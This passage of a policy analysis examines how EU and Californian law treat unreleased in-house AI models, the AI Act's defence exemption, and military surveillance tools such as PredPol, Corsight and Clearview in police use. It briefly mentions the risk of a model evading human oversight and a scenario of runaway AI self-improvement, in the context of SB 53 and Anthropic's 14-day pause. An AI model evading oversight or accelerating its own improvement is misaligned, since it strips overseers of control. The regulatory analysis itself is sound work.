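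When a company uses an unreleased "teacher" model to produce training data for a "student" model sold in the EU, the student must meet the same rules as any other general-purpose model, and its provider must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Whether the rules also cover the teacher is much less clear. The company can't rely on the scientific-use exemption if it runs the teacher to improve a product. It has a better argument that producing training data is "development", which would put the teacher outside the definition of a general-purpose model. But the definition excludes only development "before" a model is placed on the market, and applying that word to a teacher the company never intends to sell is a strained reading. If the company has built the teacher into a system in service, the answer also depends on whether producing the data is essential for providing the student.

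The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models addresses part of this. Signatories must describe in a Model Report how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper point out that this detailed report is due when the company places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is the company's general safety framework. A teacher model's outputs can therefore shape a product used by millions without any report on the teacher itself. If the teacher was exempt, this is leakage through a dataset, even if the student model complies fully.

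### California's approach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also explain how they review risks before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Normally every three months, they must send a summary of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

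SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company that keeps a model in-house has therefore not deployed it, and doesn't have to publish the transparency report required for a new release. The law's duties on internal use still apply, whether or not the company calls that use research, so California avoids the argument over whether an in-house model is "on the market".

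The law also covers a much narrower range of harms than the AI Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An in-house model that unfairly rejects job applicants falls far below that threshold, although it could be part of a high-risk system in the EU.

Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies choose to report. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 does not define "extensively" and that the state receives confidential summaries without the underlying test data. The state cannot independently verify these summaries, although the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar wording. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would do less because its enforcement provisions apply only after a company releases a system externally.

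### A voluntary waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a rule for the period between training and release. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, presents the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

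The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

The rule still targets the right stage, because it applies from the end of training, whether or not the model is sold or released. But its scope is narrow. Engineers may use the new model to write product code on the first day, and the wording doesn't clearly cover snapshots that staff use while training continues. Distilling the model into a successor would probably count as capabilities research, but the company decides that for itself.

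Outsiders may be able to check some of the ways AI companies use their unreleased models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, and said it planned to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Those evaluators could see when staff first used a model and for what, which a regulator would need to know to determine when the model left the research exemption. Under a voluntary rule, however, they couldn't penalise the company for starting to use a model early.

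## Checking a claim to the defence or national security exemption

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts systems for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike the scientific-use exemption in Article 2(6), this exemption depends on the purpose for which somebody sells the system, puts it into service or uses it, not on why it was built. A surveillance system that an arms company designed for an army loses the exemption when a city council starts using it. An ordinary translation program is exempt while military intelligence runs it on intercepted messages.

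A 2021 compromise text from the member states exempted systems "developed or used exclusively" for military or national security purposes, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper on the draft by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The final text of Article 2(3) no longer mentions development, and Osborne Clarke's mark-up shows that the July 2026 amendment left that provision unchanged.

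### What the words require

The exemption applies "where and in so far" as a system serves an exempt purpose, so the same system can be exempt for one organisation and regulated for another. The phrase also qualifies the word "exclusively", which on its own might mean that a single civilian user would bring the army's use under the Act too. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, rules out that reading by allowing defence and security bodies to keep using a system for exempt purposes even when the Act applies to it for other reasons. "Exclusively" is therefore best read as applying to each sale and each use separately.

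"With or without modification" means that an army is exempt whether it uses a commercial product as sold or retrains it first. The phrase doesn't exempt a seller who removes a product's military functions before offering it to a city, because the exemption depends on the new purpose.

The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a user's military status doesn't by itself make a use exempt. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of a private operator that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency to gather intelligence, which is exempt. Soldiers' use of their drones to find flood victims is not exempt, because Recital 24 lists humanitarian purposes among those the Act covers. Peacekeeping is harder to classify. ECNL asked whether a force that identifies faces and reads emotions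 during a peacekeeping mission has a military purpose, and pointed out that the EU treaties list peacekeeping and humanitarian tasks together as missions that may use military means. The final text doesn't settle the question.

Article 2(3) also exempts systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. An allied army outside the EU can analyse satellite images and send the results to a European defence ministry without either of them coming under the Act. If the ministry forwards the results to the police for a criminal case, the use is no longer exclusively military.

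The research exemptions cover "AI systems or AI models", but the defence exemption refers only to systems. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU solely to armies would therefore have to rely on a separate sentence in Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security. It is uncertain whether that sentence applies to a supplier's duties for a model.

### Temporary civilian use and dual-use products

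Under Recital 24, the Act applies when somebody uses a military system "temporarily or permanently" for civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement or public security purposes. There is no minimum period. The organisation using the system for the new purpose should ensure that the system complies with the Act, and the European Commission adds in its 2025 guidelines that the organisation has to verify this before the use begins.

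The article itself leads to the same result on scope, since a police operation is not an exclusively military use. The recital also identifies who is responsible, and its non-binding status could matter on that point. A police force that borrows a system hasn't developed it or had it developed, so it isn't obviously a provider. Article 25(1) can make a user responsible as a provider after a change of purpose. The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on that article in May 2026.

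The Commission calls a system dual-use if its provider offers it from the start for both an exempt purpose and a regulated one. The provider must make the product comply, whoever buys it first. The Commission's example is a company that offers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for both law enforcement and national security. An army or intelligence service that buys the product still has no duties when using it for its own exempt work.

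A company that supplies both civilian and national security customers can sell them all one compliant product. A second version makes sense only if the army wants something the Act forbids or makes expensive. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, concludes that such companies will have to develop at least two types of system, one compliant and one not, but the recital doesn't require that. Vogiatzoglou doubts that building systems solely for national security to avoid the Act would be profitable.

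### How to sort a mixed product

For a product with several users, "is it military?" is too broad a question. It has to be broken up.

1. Separate the customers. List everyone who has had the system, including borrowers, trial users and agencies that receive only its output.

2. Separate the purposes. Record what each customer does with the output. One customer may need several entries, for example an army that guards its bases and also helps with rescues.

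3. Separate the versions. Find out whether the customers have the same system, and collect the manuals, contracts and sales material for each version.

4. Decide for each combination. Establish whether the Act applies, then whether the use is banned, high-risk or neither, and then whether the relevant duties had started on that date.

Sellers have some influence over the third step, because the intended purpose depends on what they write. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, however, a provider can't avoid high-risk status by excluding certain uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. A "defence only" label should likewise count for little if the company's brochure shows the product at a street demonstration.

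Splitting the software may not secure the exemption either. Under the draft, components count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A company that sells the police a harmless-looking viewer and leaves the analysis in a "military" module would probably be selling them a single regulated system.

### A drone system lent for one evening

Suppose a company sells an army a system in 2027 for analysing drone video. The contract and manuals mention only reconnaissance and guarding bases. In June 2028, the army lends the system to a city police force for a football final.

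The army's own use is exempt before and after the match. The company's sale is also exempt, as long as the company did not offer the product to police forces or help with the loan. If its engineers reconfigure the system for the stadium, the company is helping to supply a law enforcement tool and would find it hard to argue that its role was exclusively military. The Act covers the police's use for the whole evening. It still applies if soldiers fly the drones at the police's request, because its definition of law enforcement includes activities carried out on the police's behalf.

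The police have different obligations depending on which functions they switch on. The results below follow the European Commission's 2025 guidelines and its 2026 draft.

| Function used at the match | Likely status in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| Mapping crowd density to predict dangerous areas | Not high-risk, if it doesn't profile individuals |
| Spotting weapons or hazards | Probably not high-risk, unless the system also has biometric functions |
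| Detecting anger or aggression in spectators | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
| Picking out possible offenders by profiling people | High-risk, and banned if it predicts crime from profiling alone |
| Matching faces live against a watchlist | Banned for police in public places, with narrow exceptions that normally need prior authorisation |

Which of the Act's rules apply depends on the date as well as the system's function. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties are delayed until 2 December 2027, including for law enforcement, according to National Law Review. The police could therefore use the emotion detector at a match in December 2026 without meeting those duties, though data protection law would still apply.

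Older equipment may get a further delay. High-risk systems intended for public authorities that were on the market or in service before a cut-off date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless somebody significantly changes their design first. A use outside the Act, such as an army's, probably can't start this grace period. But the draft guidelines don't discuss the point, and a police force that borrows a system from the army might argue that the army's earlier use counts.

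In June 2028 the police would need evidence that the emotion detector works on football crowds, but the manufacturer tested it for military reconnaissance. Nobody is likely to complete a conformity assessment for one match. The police can lawfully use the density map with the high-risk functions off, or hire a civilian product that already complies. If they switch everything on, they break the law, though nobody outside the police and the army may find out.

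### National security or public security

The police might say that the match was a national security operation because of a terrorist threat. EU case law makes that claim hard to prove or to dismiss outright.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, "such as terrorist activities". Later judgments excluded road safety and the administration of justice from national security. But Vogiatzoglou shows that EU law defines public security in nearly the same terms. An EU regulation on data flows describes public security as a response to a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, including threats to institutions, to the survival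 of the population and to military interests.

The Court distinguishes a threat to national security from the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances or serious crime by the threat's nature, seriousness and specific circumstances. Vogiatzoglou reads this mainly as a distinction in time, between a threat that is present or foreseeable and one that is always there. The distinction gives a manufacturer little help, because nobody can know at the time of sale which kind of threat a customer will face. ECNL had made a similar objection to the draft, arguing that it was impossible to define a technology in advance as exclusively for national security. Its example was the Pegasus spyware, nominally a national security tool, which governments allegedly also used for law enforcement.

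The Act bans live facial recognition by police but makes an exception, with safeguards, for preventing terrorist attacks. Legislators would hardly have needed that exception if every counter-terrorism operation were already outside the Act. A mention of terrorism therefore can't be enough to put a system outside the Act, and a police force looking for suspects to arrest is doing law enforcement even if the crime is terrorism.

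The European Commission takes this functional approach in its 2026 draft. An intelligence service that investigates crimes is performing law enforcement, and a system intended for that work can be high-risk. If a provider intends a system for both police and intelligence services, the system is high-risk, but the intelligence services have no duties as deployers. The same applies to a system that police and intelligence services build together, if police work is one of its intended uses. A system is fully exempt only if it is meant solely for intelligence services acting outside law enforcement. Under the 2025 guidelines, the Act covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

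This works well when a system has a clear user and a written purpose, but less well when an intelligence service passes a name to the police, because the search that produced the name may be exempt while the arrest is ordinary police work. Data protection law can apply to some of these cases. According to Vogiatzoglou, that law's national security exclusion covers only purely governmental activity, so the law still applies if, for example, an internet provider originally collected the data.

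Vogiatzoglou goes further, saying that the AI Act's exemption arguably contradicts the Court because it covers private companies, whereas the Court had confined the national security exception to the state's own activities. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in European policing and border control, likewise describes a clash over the exemption's scope and predicts substantial litigation about the Act. But the Court was deciding whether existing EU privacy rules applied to telecoms companies that had to keep or hand over data. It didn't hold that every new EU law must regulate private security contractors, and legislators can usually choose how far a law extends. A court is more likely to read "national security" narrowly than to strike out the exemption, since it already interprets security exceptions strictly.

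Until a case gets that far, national authorities will decide, and they may decide differently. Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to stretch national security to cover public security or even border management.

### Does the check come too late?

A military system that enters civilian use may face its first assessment under the Act years after its design. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports a disagreement about whether that is good enough. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says it is not, because by then regulators can't fully examine how the developers collected the data, how they trained the model or what assumptions they built in. He adds that military systems are designed to treat people as potential threats, and that this design remains in civilian use. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX says the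 training data may be classified, biased by the operations that produced it, or collected without consent.

Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, argues that military AI is already governed. Defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that Gambula calls "de facto mandatory". Slijper doubts that these standards are enough, because military systems keep changing and would need to be monitored continuously against civilian requirements.

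Gambula is right that an exempt system may still have been checked, but this only partly answers the objection. An army tests whether a system finds vehicles in a combat zone. It has no reason to measure how often the system mistakes a spectator for a suspect, or whether it does so more often for some ethnic groups. Military certification is useful mainly for the records it produces, which help a civilian assessor only if the army releases them.

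Ajanovic's objection is also too broad. The Act doesn't require civilian systems to be assessed during development either, because Article 2(8) exempts that stage. A start-up building a policing tool and an arms company building a battlefield tool both face their first formal check when they approach the civilian market. But the start-up knows which records it will need, while the arms company may have kept different ones or be unable to show them. In law, missing evidence should stop a high-risk system from reaching the market. Late assessment endangers the public mainly when the authority accepts an incomplete file or never learns that the system has a new user. Statewatch's complaint that the Act permits widespread secrecy over security AI is therefore important, because a check is easier to skip when outsiders can't see it.

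EDRi would prefer safeguards on military AI itself. These could preserve the evidence, but member states insisted on the exemption and are unlikely to accept such safeguards from the EU. A narrower duty to keep training and test records for any system with a plausible civilian use would address much of Ajanovic's concern without interfering in military decisions.

### What happens after European Defence Fund projects

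Such a duty would fit naturally into the European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for defence research and development. Besliu describes two of the fund's AI projects. FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes the German company HENSOLDT, develops AI that can adapt in military settings with little data. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by the Spanish company Indra, aims to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.

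Both companies also work on dual-use technology. Indra's IndraMind is meant for defence operations and for modernising civil infrastructure. HENSOLDT makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, though it told Besliu that neither the computers nor the sensors had gone into civilian use. Besliu found no transfer of AI from either project, but neither company has explained what would stop data, tools or knowledge from moving between its military and civilian work. HENSOLDT referred questions about FaRADAI to the project's coordinator and the responsible EU authority.

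No EU institution has the authority to follow these systems once a project ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Besliu contrasts this with the US Department of Defense, where one office oversees AI from development to deployment. Gambula says national sovereignty prevents the EU from copying that model, and suggests that member states use common European defence standards as a baseline. Each state would still decide whether to adopt them.

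EU policy encourages transfer between civilian and military work. The European Parliament's amending text on funding programmes welcomes "mutually beneficial spill-over effects" between the two. That is a reasonable aim for public money, but nobody at EU level is responsible for noticing when defence work becomes a civilian product. The AI Act's duties still apply to that product. A buyer who wants to know whether its model came from a defence project has to ask the seller.

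### Civilian models that go to defence and come back

Much military AI first moves the other way, from civilian markets to the military. Vogiatzoglou notes that security agencies may lack the money and expertise to build their own systems, and that useful AI typically starts with commercial providers. In the United States, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards that prevent the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic had resisted as of March 2026, according to Besliu.

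Under Recital 24, a civilian system is exempt while somebody uses it for defence, with or without changes. The civilian version stays regulated. The general rule also covers a military version later resold to civilian agencies, because that sale has a regulated purpose, although the recital doesn't discuss this case separately.

Suppose a company retrains its public chatbot on military documents, removes its refusals to discuss weapons and supplies the result to a European army. Two years later, it offers the same version to civilian ministries. The company can't rely on the public chatbot's compliance, because the recital's exception covers only a system that already complies itself, and the military version was trained on different data and has fewer safeguards.

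The duties then depend on what the system is for. Helping officials draft letters would trigger few of them, while helping to decide asylum claims or welfare benefits is generally high-risk. Under the European Commission's 2026 draft, a general-purpose system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. A product advertised simply as "AI for government" could therefore be high-risk before any ministry has decided how to use it.

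## Military technology in police, border and commercial use

The best-known cases of military AI in civilian hands came before any law written for AI, so the companies involved could not have evaded one. PredPol, a crime-forecasting program, went on sale in 2012, and aircraft with wide-area cameras filmed Baltimore in 2016 and again in 2020. The two cases show that ideas passed between military research and police forces, and that police used the results with little independent testing. The face recognition companies Corsight and Clearview AI are more recent, and both have security customers, but the record doesn't show that their technology started in the military.

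### PredPol and the Army's grants

In May 2006 the US Army Research Office funded two professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, Andrea Bertozzi and Jeffrey Brantingham, to find statistical patterns in events. According to Truthout's *From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley, Police Use Analytics*, the grant's title mentioned counterterrorism, and the team went on to model civilian deaths in Iraq and insurgent activity. Military funding continued for years, and in their report on a later field trial, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) acknowledge grants from Army, Navy and Air Force research offices and one from the civilian National Science Foundation.

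Military funding for the research behind software many police forces use is well documented, but Truthout goes too far in concluding that the software originated in work on tracking insurgents. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, the 2011 paper behind PredPol by Mohler, Short and colleagues, acknowledges Army support, but its method came from seismology and was tried on residential burglaries. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary seems to do the same for further burglaries in its neighbourhood. The model therefore gives each place a background rate of crime and raises it for every recent crime nearby, by less as time passes and distance grows.

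In Mathnasium's *Archeologist, Anthropologist, Crime Fighter*, Brantingham says the team was asking why burglaries cluster when it came across the mathematics of earthquakes. Roadside bombs in Iraq then turned out to follow a similar pattern. Brantingham co-founded the company and had a commercial reason to prefer this version, but the 2011 paper is consistent with it.

Some methods also moved from policing to the military. *Navy Wants Insurgent-Predicting Program* (2006), published four months before the Army grant, describes a request for software to forecast insurgent attacks that drew on existing models of where crime occurs. Los Angeles, later a customer, was also a place to develop methods for the Army. In a 2009 report to the military, which Truthout quotes, the UCLA researchers wrote that their work with the city's police "will provide the Army with a plethora of new data-intensive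 predictive algorithms".

So a method moved in both directions. PredPol's software fits its model to a city's own crime reports, so it did not need weights trained on Iraqi attacks. In the Foothill Division of Los Angeles, it used six years of reports. By 2012 officers there were getting daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, where the program predicted crime. Brantingham and George Mohler, a former UCLA researcher, set up PredPol with business partners that year, and Truthout puts the average contract at over $100,000.

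No US law required a crime-forecasting program to pass a test before a police force bought it. The EU AI Act might not change much for programs like PredPol, because its ban on predicting crime from profiling covers predictions about individuals, while PredPol predicts where crime will happen.

The developers tested the software's forecasts against those of police crime analysts. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, the 2015 trial paper, covers three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England. The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Patrols that followed the software's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4% as a function of patrol time, while patrols that followed the analysts' forecasts had no significant effect. This is better evidence than most police technology has, but the paper's authors included the company's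 founders and employees of both police forces.

Later outside checks measured different things and were much less favourable. The Markup (2021) analysed where the predictions fell and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Its reporters later checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, leaving out places that police had patrolled. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A program can be wrong more than 99% of the time and still beat an analyst, because the small area each prediction covers rarely has a burglary on a given shift.

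### Aerial cameras over Baltimore

The link between Baltimore's aerial surveillance and the military is Ross McNutt, a former Air Force officer who worked on Angel Fire, a US military camera system. Angel Fire flew over Iraq so that analysts could trace a bomber's vehicle back from an explosion to where it had come from. McNutt then founded Persistent Surveillance Systems, which offered the same method to police. This establishes a transfer of expertise and technique but not of military equipment, software or data, so it does not support the common claim that Baltimore flew a war camera.

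Baltimore police and the company first flew without telling the public. LexPlug's *Leaders of Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) says the flights were disclosed in August 2016, when an outcry ended them, and that a new programme was announced in December 2019. The second programme ran for six months in 2020 and was funded by private philanthropy. Yu, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that it flew an estimated 12 hours a day over 90% of the city.

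The only rule that stopped the programme was the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant. A panel of three judges initially found no violation, reasoning that people appeared only as what *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021) calls "pixelated dots" and that short-term tracking in public invades no legitimate expectation of privacy. The full Fourth Circuit reversed that result by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). It held that looking at the recordings is a search and needs a warrant, because they let police deduce things from the whole of a person's movements. A track that starts at someone's front door comes close to identifying them, even if they appear only as a dot.

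By the time the court ruled, the pilot was over and the city had decided not to renew it. The police had deleted most of the recordings and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The judges disagreed because the police had kept the data that "proved fruitful", according to Justia's summary of *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Their ruling would apply equally to a camera with no military origin.

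Outside researchers, including the RAND Corporation, were to use the 2020 pilot flights to judge whether the cameras helped detectives solve serious crimes, so residents had to be filmed before that question could be answered. Success in Iraq could not have answered it, because following one car along a desert road is a different task from following one dot among hundreds on a street with trees and tall buildings. Police may also have to explain a gap in the track to a jury, which an intelligence analyst does not.

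### Corsight, from airports to Gaza and Essex

The Israeli military has reportedly used software from the Israeli company Corsight in Gaza, and Essex Police use the company's software in England. Frank Slijper of PAX, quoted by Besliu, cites Corsight when warning about military AI in civilian life. But the dates don't support the idea that the product was originally military.

Corsight's facial recognition technology came out of research at the Technion, an Israeli university, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight joins facial recognition market with launch of global operations*. Its parent company, Cortica, also worked on vision systems for cars. In 2020 a Canadian fund specialising in security technology led a $5 million investment in Corsight. The company said at the time that its customers already included airports and hospitals in Europe, banks and mines in Africa, and police departments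 and border crossings in South America (Biometric Update's *Corsight AI raises $5M to market and develop real-time facial biometrics* repeats the list). It was also pitching the software as a way to catch people who broke quarantine.

After October 2023, Israeli military intelligence officers reportedly used Corsight's face recognition software alongside Google Photos in Gaza to look for Hamas members and hostages. The Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, relays whistleblowers' claims that face recognition at checkpoints flagged civilians as wanted militants and led to wrongful arrests. Essex Police began using Corsight's software in August 2024 through the British contractor Digital Barriers.

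Byline Times' *Police Force Faces Backlash Over Facial Recognition Technology Linked to Surveillance* (2025) shows that the facial recognition technology used by Essex Police and in Gaza comes from the same supplier, Corsight. It doesn't show that faces from Gaza, or model weights adjusted there, went into the product Essex uses, and only Corsight could say whether they did. The argument some critics make against buying from Corsight at all doesn't depend on the answer. On the question of whether military technology reached civilian use, however, the documented order is that the technology was a commercial product before it was used militarily, and British police adopted it after that.

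Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but Essex Police had to comply with data protection law and with a duty on public bodies to consider the effects of their decisions on equality. Article 2(3) and Recital 24 of the Act would exempt use by an army but not by the police. Border agencies may get longer to adapt, because the Act exempts the EU's large-scale databases and information systems until 2030, as Statewatch points out.

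The testing is unusually well documented because the force published its reasoning. Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the deployments, writes in *Equality impact assessment* that there was no nationally agreed standard and, until very recently, no approved or mandatory test. Each force had to make "reasonable endeavours" to get test results from its supplier. Corsight supplied two sets of American results from 2022. The force then ran its own two-day test in July 2024, using police officers as subjects, and began street deployments the following month.

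The independent tests came afterwards:

- In February 2025 researchers from Cambridge University sent 188 actors past the cameras. At the force's normal setting the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watch list, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, and it recognised Black people more often than others.
- The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) ran the software on recorded video of 401 volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At the same setting it recognised 89%.

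Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, said that Essex had taken the company's claims at face value and used a system it had "not even tested". The last claim is wrong, because Essex had tested the system in July. But that test, two days with a group of officers, could not have revealed a difference between ethnic groups. The study that did reveal one took place six months after the first deployment. Big Brother Watch had also found the force citing a setting that came from tests of another company's algorithm.

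Essex Police paused its facial recognition cameras on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. One came from an image so small that the system should have rejected it. Another involved a side-on photograph of a missing child, which the system matched with a score well above the threshold. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, link the pause to the Cambridge study, while Jennings cites both the study and the false alerts. Corsight changed the algorithm, the force raised its minimum image sizes, and deployments resumed in April 2026. Corsight has since reported 353,000 scans without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

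An EU provider of a high-risk system would have to do much of this before sale, but Essex did it afterwards, which no law prohibited.

### Clearview AI and its customers' exemption

Clearview, an American company, built its product from civilian data. Its programs copy photographs of faces from the public internet, and its database held over 20 billion of them by October 2022. A customer uploads a picture and gets back similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Retailers were among the early users, but in a 2022 settlement in Illinois the company agreed to stop selling access to most private businesses. It now sells to police and national security bodies, so the data has moved from civilian life to the security services. The legal dispute is about whether the company can claim an exemption because of what its customers do.

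British organisations ran 721 searches in a trial of Clearview's service between June 2019 and March 2020. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview about £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction over a foreign company serving foreign governments, and a tribunal agreed in 2023.

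The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) overturned that decision. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and Clearview argued that its work "intersects" with its clients' state functions closely enough to share the exclusion. The judges held that the exclusion covers only activities over which member states have kept control, and that a private supplier's scraping and matching is not one of them. They also held that sorting and storing faces by machine for possible later use can count as monitoring people's behaviour, even if nobody is watching. The case went back to the lower tribunal for a decision on the fine, but the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview has since obtained permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal.

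The AI Act and the GDPR can treat the same security supplier in the EU differently. A system sold solely to an intelligence service can be outside the AI Act, but on the Upper Tribunal's reading, the GDPR still covers the company's own handling of facial images. Where the defence exemption does not apply, the AI Act bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping.

The tribunal record mentions an accuracy score above 99% in a US government test. The service shows customers up to 120 similar faces, each with a green or amber circle, but gives no percentage. The customer decides whether any of them is the right person.

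### Why military results don't carry over

When vendors describe their software as "proven in the field", they are usually reporting how often it identified the people being sought. A civilian buyer also needs to know what share of its alerts will be wrong, which depends on factors the vendor doesn't control. The most important is the base rate, the proportion of people scanned who are on the watchlist.

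The National Physical Laboratory's figures allow a rough calculation. The facial recognition software compares each passing face with every image on a watch list and raises an alert if the similarity score passes a threshold. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 images on the list, the system recognises 89% of listed people and wrongly flags about one in 5,700 other people. Suppose that 20 listed people pass the camera in each of the following settings. The checkpoint and the crowds are hypothetical.

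| Setting | People scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military checkpoint, 18,000 images, threshold 55 | 1,000 | 18 | 0.2 | 99% |
| High street, same list and threshold | 100,000 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| High street, 1,800 images, threshold 55 | 100,000 | 18 | 2 | 91% |
| High street, 18,000 images, threshold 45 | 100,000 | 19 | 120 | 13% |

The software is the same in the first two rows. Almost all of the soldiers' alerts are correct, compared with half of the police's, because the police scan a hundred times as many people to find the same 20.

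The third row shows the effect of the list's length. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to it, because every extra image is another chance of an accidental resemblance. This also limits the value of the American results that Corsight gave Essex. One of them came from comparing photographs in pairs, at a setting where the software wrongly matches about one pair in 1,000. Essex had 1,322 people on its list on one day in October 2024, so at that setting roughly three in four passers-by would have matched somebody. The force therefore had to run the software much more strictly, and the small differences between ethnic groups in the American test did not show how large the differences would be in Essex.

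The last row concerns the consequences of mistakes. An army looking for a bomber may prefer a low threshold, since it fears a missed attacker more than a wrongful stop. That choice produces about one false alert at a checkpoint with few people but 120 on the high street, each of which may lead an officer to stop an innocent person. Essex faced a mild version of this dilemma when it replayed the October footage at a threshold of 40 and found four apparent matches that the live system had missed. The police's chief scientific adviser still advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need.

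Image quality can change the result just as much. With the same software and threshold, the laboratory's recognition rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The gap between its overall 89% and Cambridge's 50.7% is larger still, although the software may have changed between the two tests. Military footage is often filmed by drones or shows people who are hiding their faces. Corsight advertises that it can recognise someone with less than half of the face visible, which is useful for that work, but this doesn't establish the error rate for cameras on a van outside a shopping centre.

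Populations also differ, so an average error rate can be misleading. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 images, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 1,900 people overall but one for about every 375 Black women. At a threshold of 55, it found no statistically significant difference between groups and called the system equitable. That finding rests on seven false alerts from three people, none of them white, which is too few to show that the system treats the groups equally.

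By February 2026 the Essex force had scanned almost 2.6 million faces on the street and counted four false alerts, far fewer than the roughly 50 implied by the laboratory's rate for a watch list of about 2,000 images. One likely reason is that the laboratory's estimate is rough. Another is that its volunteers and watch list included far more Black and Asian people than a typical Essex crowd does, and those were the people the software confused in the test. A force in a more diverse city could get a different error rate from the same product with the same settings. It would have to measure that rate on its own streets, as it would with software that came from an army.

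## Tracing research-only models and datasets into products

Research models and datasets are easier to trace than software from security suppliers, because their makers usually publish them and later users often name them in papers or code.

Many research models and datasets carry a research-only licence, which is a private permission from the rights holder, not an exemption from the scope of a law. A company that puts a non-commercial model into a product breaks the licence even if the product meets every safety rule, and paying for a commercial licence does not ensure that the product complies with safety law. The licence is mainly useful to an investigator as a clue to where a component came from and what its makers thought it was fit for.

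### Weights that escaped their licence

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't recall the ones people already had.

In March a Stanford team fine-tuned (further trained) the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. They called the result Alpaca and allowed only non-commercial use. Vicuna's developers also built their chatbot on LLaMA. At first they published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users needed a copy of LLaMA, either licensed or leaked, to run it.

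In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 on terms that let most companies use it commercially, which left businesses little reason to run the leaked version of the original LLaMA. No AI safety law covered the leak, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Meta's private remedies were also weak, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, and a stranger who downloads a file from 4chan has signed no contract with Meta.

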